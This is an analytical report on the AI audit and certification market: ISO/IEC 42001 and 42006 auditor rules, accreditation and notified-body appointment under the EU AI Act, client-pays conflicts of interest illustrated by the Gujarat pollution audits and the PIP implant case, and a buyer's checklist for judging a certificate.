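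Existing information-security certifiers also have a temporary advantage. The leader of an AI audit normally needs experience from at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027, three ISO/IEC 27001 audits will do instead. A firm with a large information-security business can therefore appoint team leaders now, while a startup that enters in 2028 will have to hire people with AI audit experience or find a way for its own staff to gain it.

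A known brand matters most when the client's customers never read the audit report. If a customer's purchasing department only wants to see a certificate, the client has little reason to pay for an unusually thorough auditor. It might pay a little more for a name the department recognises, but otherwise it will look for the lowest price. MarketsandMarkets reports that growing competition is already putting pressure on prices across the testing, inspection and certification industry.

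Certifiers can't just cut the number of audit days, so they have to compete on the day rate. Clients can save money by narrowing the scope. According to the AIQI Consortium, the standard allows an organisation to certify a single department. Fewer people then count towards the audit time. This is legitimate, but it gives clients a financial reason to buy a certificate that covers little, and a reader who sees only the logo will not notice the narrow scope.

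Startups probably have better prospects in technical testing than in management-system certificates. No table sets the number of days for testing a fraud detector, as one does for management-system audits, so a firm with unusual expertise can charge for it. It can sell that expertise through a large certifier only for some assessments. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another organisation, although they can engage individual outside auditors and experts, but notified bodies under the AI Act may subcontract technical tasks. Once compulsory assessments begin, a testing startup might therefore do better selling to TIC companies than competing with them.

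### How strong is the demand?

The best evidence of demand comes from customers who make a certificate a condition of doing business. Microsoft's supplier programme requires some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. These suppliers can't postpone the audit without putting their contracts at risk. Other companies get certified to answer customers' questionnaires about AI risk in a standard way. Their demand is weaker, because a good written answer might satisfy the customer just as well.

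Public bodies also want independent evidence, but they do not always buy it from outside firms. Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 officials and suppliers in British defence, policing and national security between August and October 2025. Intelligence agencies had adopted AI before much of an outside assurance market existed, so they built their own expertise and still do most of the work themselves. Defence officials called outside help "critical" because they lacked skilled staff. The police outsourced tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. Interviewees also described tight budgets, slow procurement and confusion about what assurance firms were offering. Police forces tended to reuse the same few suppliers that had already passed security vetting, which puts startups without clearance at a disadvantage.

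Because the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations, the law adds less short-term demand for assessments than the TIC companies had reason to expect. Their customers may still buy voluntary assessments to prepare, but they can now wait for the remaining standards before spending money.

Illinois has gone further for the most capable models. It is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. Only a handful of companies train such models, so there will be few audits, though each could be large. TIC companies may not win this work. Specialist evaluators have a head start, and the TÜV companies' own association says that the expertise for testing frontier AI still has to be developed.

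The TÜV-Verband has also commissioned a survey on AI, for which the polling company forsa questioned 1,009 people in 2026. The association's members sell AI assessments, so it has an interest in finding that people want them. A bigger problem is that respondents can say they want independent checks without having to pay for them. Companies that develop or buy AI will pay for most of these assessments, and a survey of the public cannot show how many of those companies would spend €33,000 on a certificate.

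## How to check an assessor's competence and independence

Thorough and careless audits can lead to identical ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so anyone relying on a certificate also has to look at the assessor. Accreditors such as DAkkS, UKAS, RvA and Accredia in Europe and ANAB in the United States do part of this work. Each EU country has a single accreditor, which Jacobs and colleagues describe as a non-profit public authority. No domestic rival can attract its customers by being more lenient, although international groups can apply to accreditors abroad through their subsidiaries.

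### Who checks the assessors

According to DAkkS's *Step 3*, DAkkS staff visit the assessor, examine documents and samples, and interview employees or watch them work. They can also demand personnel records. Watching an audit is probably the most useful of these checks for AI, because a training record cannot show whether an auditor would notice a badly designed bias test.

Accreditors in turn evaluate each other. European Accreditation's *EA Report to Global ACI & Regions* (2026) counts 44 accreditors that have signed its mutual recognition agreement, including DAkkS, UKAS, RvA and Accredia. They normally undergo a full re-evaluation every four years, according to European Accreditation's *Decisions by the MAC for DANAK the Danish NAB*. RvA kept its status in the first half of 2026. DAkkS was still waiting for its re-evaluation at the end of June, and its *News Archive* announced a visit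 by an international team for September.

These evaluations cover broad fields, such as product certification or testing, none of which is specific to AI. A good result is strong evidence that an accreditor follows proper procedures, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise a good tester of machine-learning models.

### Who appoints notified bodies

Besides accreditation, an assessor needs to be appointed as a notified body before it can carry out the AI Act's compulsory assessments. Germany's rules are in the KI-MIG, the national AI law that took effect on 29 July 2026. *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) divides the work by type of AI system.

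For biometric systems, DAkkS assesses and monitors the assessors, but another authority appoints them. For now, that is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI in German), which is unrelated to BSI, the British company that sells AI certificates. Once Germany names an authority to supervise the market under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, that authority will appoint them.

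For AI in regulated products, the authorities that already appoint and monitor notified bodies under each product law do the same for AI. Medical devices are the largest steady source of compulsory work. In Germany, the ZLG, not DAkkS, appoints and monitors their notified bodies, as the consultancy Johner Institute explains. A manufacturer of diagnostic software is therefore unlikely to find its notified body's authorisation in the DAkkS register.

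An appointment can be temporary or come with conditions, and it takes effect only if neither the European Commission nor another member state objects. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, supports the notifying authorities in difficult cases. Its main task is market surveillance, so it can act against AI systems already on sale.

The Commission lists appointed bodies in a public database called NANDO, together with the tasks each may perform. A company's website is not enough to confirm an appointment. DEKRA's *EU AI Act* describes the company as accredited and "authorized to perform conformity assessments" on biometric systems, but a provider still needs to find the appointment in NANDO. TÜV SÜD has told manufacturers that the procedures for appointing notified bodies were still under way, and the European Union acknowledged in the Digital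 Omnibus that member states had been late setting up their arrangements for conformity assessment. New appointments can appear at any time, so providers should check NANDO shortly before signing a contract.

### What the standards ask of assessors

Accreditors judge certifiers of AI management systems against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all management-system certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. The Indian accreditor NABCB uses a checklist that reproduces much of both standards.

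Besides the work experience described earlier, each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, at least 24 hours of relevant training, and practice in auditing other management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, data quality, bias and the assessment of AI's effects on people. It must also know how to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. Auditors can divide the technical knowledge among themselves, so a team may need only one expert in computer vision, for example.

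These requirements are sensible for auditing an organisation, but one year of AI-related work is little preparation for challenging a client's engineers. The client may also declare source code or raw data too confidential to show. The certifier must then decide whether it can still audit the management system adequately. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. An auditor may therefore complete a proper ISO/IEC 42001 audit without examining the model.

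For assessments by notified bodies under Annex VII of the AI Act, European accreditors prefer a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, for bodies that certify products, processes and services. European Accreditation's *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project* (2026) explains the general reasoning. When countries accredit notified bodies against different standards, their accreditations are hard to compare, and a body in one country may face requirements that are cheaper to meet than its competitor's in another. The accreditors therefore settled on one standard for each procedure. They see examining a product's design as certification, not just inspection, and ISO/IEC 17065 also brings in the rules for competent testing laboratories.

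An accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 therefore does not show that a company is ready for Annex VII. For ordinary products assessed under module H, a procedure that relies on quality assurance alone, the accreditors nevertheless prefer ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for management-system auditors. The AI Act also requires checks of the AI's technical documentation under that procedure, so notifying authorities may need to ask for evidence of technical skill beyond what the preferred standard requires.

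Another planned standard, ISO/IEC 42007, is meant to help organisations design schemes for certifying AI systems themselves. DAkkS, which helped write ISO/IEC 42006 and leads the new project, expects publication in late 2027. The standard should make schemes easier to compare across countries. But it guides the people who write schemes, so it will not by itself make the schemes' testers more competent. It will also probably come too late for the first version of the joint TÜV certificates.

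### Do assessors understand the models?

Critics say that TIC companies know how to audit processes but not how to examine a model. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors give this objection some support. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also supports it, arguing that an auditor who can only question a system and read its answers will miss important faults. The paper calls for auditors to be able to inspect the model's internal workings, training data, documentation and development methods.

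The second half of that list suits the TIC companies better, because they have always examined documentation and development methods. A specialist who can attack a model but never learns how its maker chose the training data also has an incomplete understanding of it.

Specialist auditors have also had difficulties in New York City, which requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of this system and concluded that the system had not become effective. The law did not clearly define an independent auditor, and auditors struggled to get the data they needed. Without that data and clear rules about what to measure, their technical skill was of limited use.

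TÜV AUSTRIA and its academic partners have tried to answer the objection with a framework that includes statistical tests of the model on independent data samples and sets minimum requirements according to risk. This approach works well for a system with a narrow task, such as finding cracks in a component, because the assessor can collect new examples and count the system's mistakes.

It is much less suited to a general-purpose model, which has almost unlimited uses. The German TÜV companies seem to recognise this. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband called for compulsory tests of frontier models before they go on the market. According to *Frontier-KI* in the trade magazine *manage it*, a joint paper with TÜV AI.Lab proposes tests during development, before release and in use, with TIC companies contributing their knowledge of industries such as energy and transport. The objection seems largely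 right for frontier models today, because the TÜV-Verband itself wants to build up the expertise for such tests. Whether it is right for a crack detector depends on the team the assessor sends.

### When the client chooses and pays

Even a competent assessor has a reason to be lenient if the company it assesses can take its business elsewhere. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for relying on private assessors in this position. The conflict gets worse when the client also buys advice from the assessor. An auditor who finds a serious fault in an AI policy that her colleagues wrote embarrasses her employer and may lose it both the audit and the advisory contract.

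Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier and any company it controls may not sell consultancy on management systems. If a related company has advised the client, the accepted remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years before certifying. The same wait applies after the certifier has done internal audits for the client, and to individual auditors who have consulted for the client. A certifier also may not suggest that using a particular consultant will make certification easier or cheaper.

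For AI clients, ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban on consultancy to information security, data protection and risk management. It also forbids certifiers to disguise an internal audit as an "inspection" or an "assessment". Certifiers may offer training if the course is open to the public and the content is generic, but not if it is tailored to one client. TÜV Rheinland can therefore certify people who attend its public AI courses, but a company that wants the certificate should be careful about ordering a course on its own AI management system. TÜV Rheinland's pre-audit is acceptable only if the auditors establish scope and readiness without telling the client how to fix its problems.

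A Siemens page markets advice, training and certification under TÜV SÜD's name. Selling all three is not in itself a breach, since different companies can provide them to different clients. But a client interested in more than one should ask which legal entity would give the advice and which would issue the certificate.

The AI Act also forbids notified bodies to offer consultancy that would compromise their independence. But under both the Act and the standards, the client still chooses and pays the assessor. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to analyse their conflicts of interest and ensure that commercial pressure does not affect their decisions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether certifiers succeed, particularly in a market where prices are already under pressure.

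### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on this arrangement comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories.

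About half the factories, chosen at random, continued to select and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency then repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. The factories also reduced their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better people. But the researchers changed several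 things at once, so the results do not show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

The incentive is the same in AI assurance, but its effect may be larger or smaller. A large TIC company has a valuable reputation to protect, and its accreditor observes some of its audits. ISO/IEC 42006 also stops certifiers from cutting an audit to a few hours to win a client. However, measuring again easily exposes a false pollution reading, whereas two honest auditors can disagree about whether a company's AI risk assessment is adequate, so leniency in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit could go unnoticed for years.

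Tests of an AI system are closer to the Gujarat case. A second laboratory could run the same face-recognition test on a sample of certified products and compare the error rates, probably at modest cost. No public authority organises the voluntary market, so someone else would have to set up such a scheme, perhaps the TÜV companies for their joint certificates. For frontier models, the TÜV-Verband has suggested that authorities or publicly commissioned independent assessors could do the tests. Public commissioning would at least take the choice of assessor away from the developer.

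### The PIP breast implants

A TÜV Rheinland subsidiary was the notified body that certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, until French authorities stopped it in 2010. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. The subsidiary visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested.

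In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products* (2017), a case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from a notified body that failed in its duties.

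A French commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Litigation continued after that. TÜV Rheinland has argued that PIP deceived it too, by hiding the industrial silicone before inspections, and that its task was to assess the quality system, not to test the implants.

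That defence is plausible as an account of what the rules required, but it should worry anyone who reads an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a statement about a product. A dishonest AI company could deceive its auditors more easily than PIP, which had to hide barrels of silicone. It could show them a carefully tested model and sell customers a different one.

Annex VII of the AI Act offers better protection because the notified body must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it, but a competent fraudster would submit tests that did. The EU responded to the PIP scandal by requiring notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII provides for periodic audits but does not require any to be unannounced, so medical AI will have a safeguard that biometric AI lacks. Most AI companies are not frauds, and an announced audit may work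 quite well for an honest company with poor testing habits.

### Checks on a certificate

A buyer can do most of the following in an afternoon, given a cooperative vendor:

1. Read the scope. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state which activities, products or services it covers, and which version of the client's list of controls the auditors used. It must also say that it does not authorise the labelling of products, so a vendor that puts the mark on its software is misusing it.
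2. Find the certifier in the accreditor's register, under the exact name of the legal entity and for the right standard. A paper copy can be out of date, as DAkkS's *Anlage zur Teil-Akkreditierungsurkunde D-PL-17186-01-04* (2026) warns in the case of a testing laboratory. The register may be foreign, as it is for DQS. For a compulsory assessment, look in NANDO as well.
3. Ask which tests the assessor performed on the AI system, on which version and with whose data. If the answer is none, the certificate is about the organisation only.
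4. Ask what else the vendor has bought from the assessor's group in the past two years, especially advice, internal audits and in-house training.
5. Ask for the date of the last surveillance audit. The certificate must show when it expires, but it need not show this date. The certifier has to confirm on request whether a certificate is still valid, which helps if the vendor is slow to reply.
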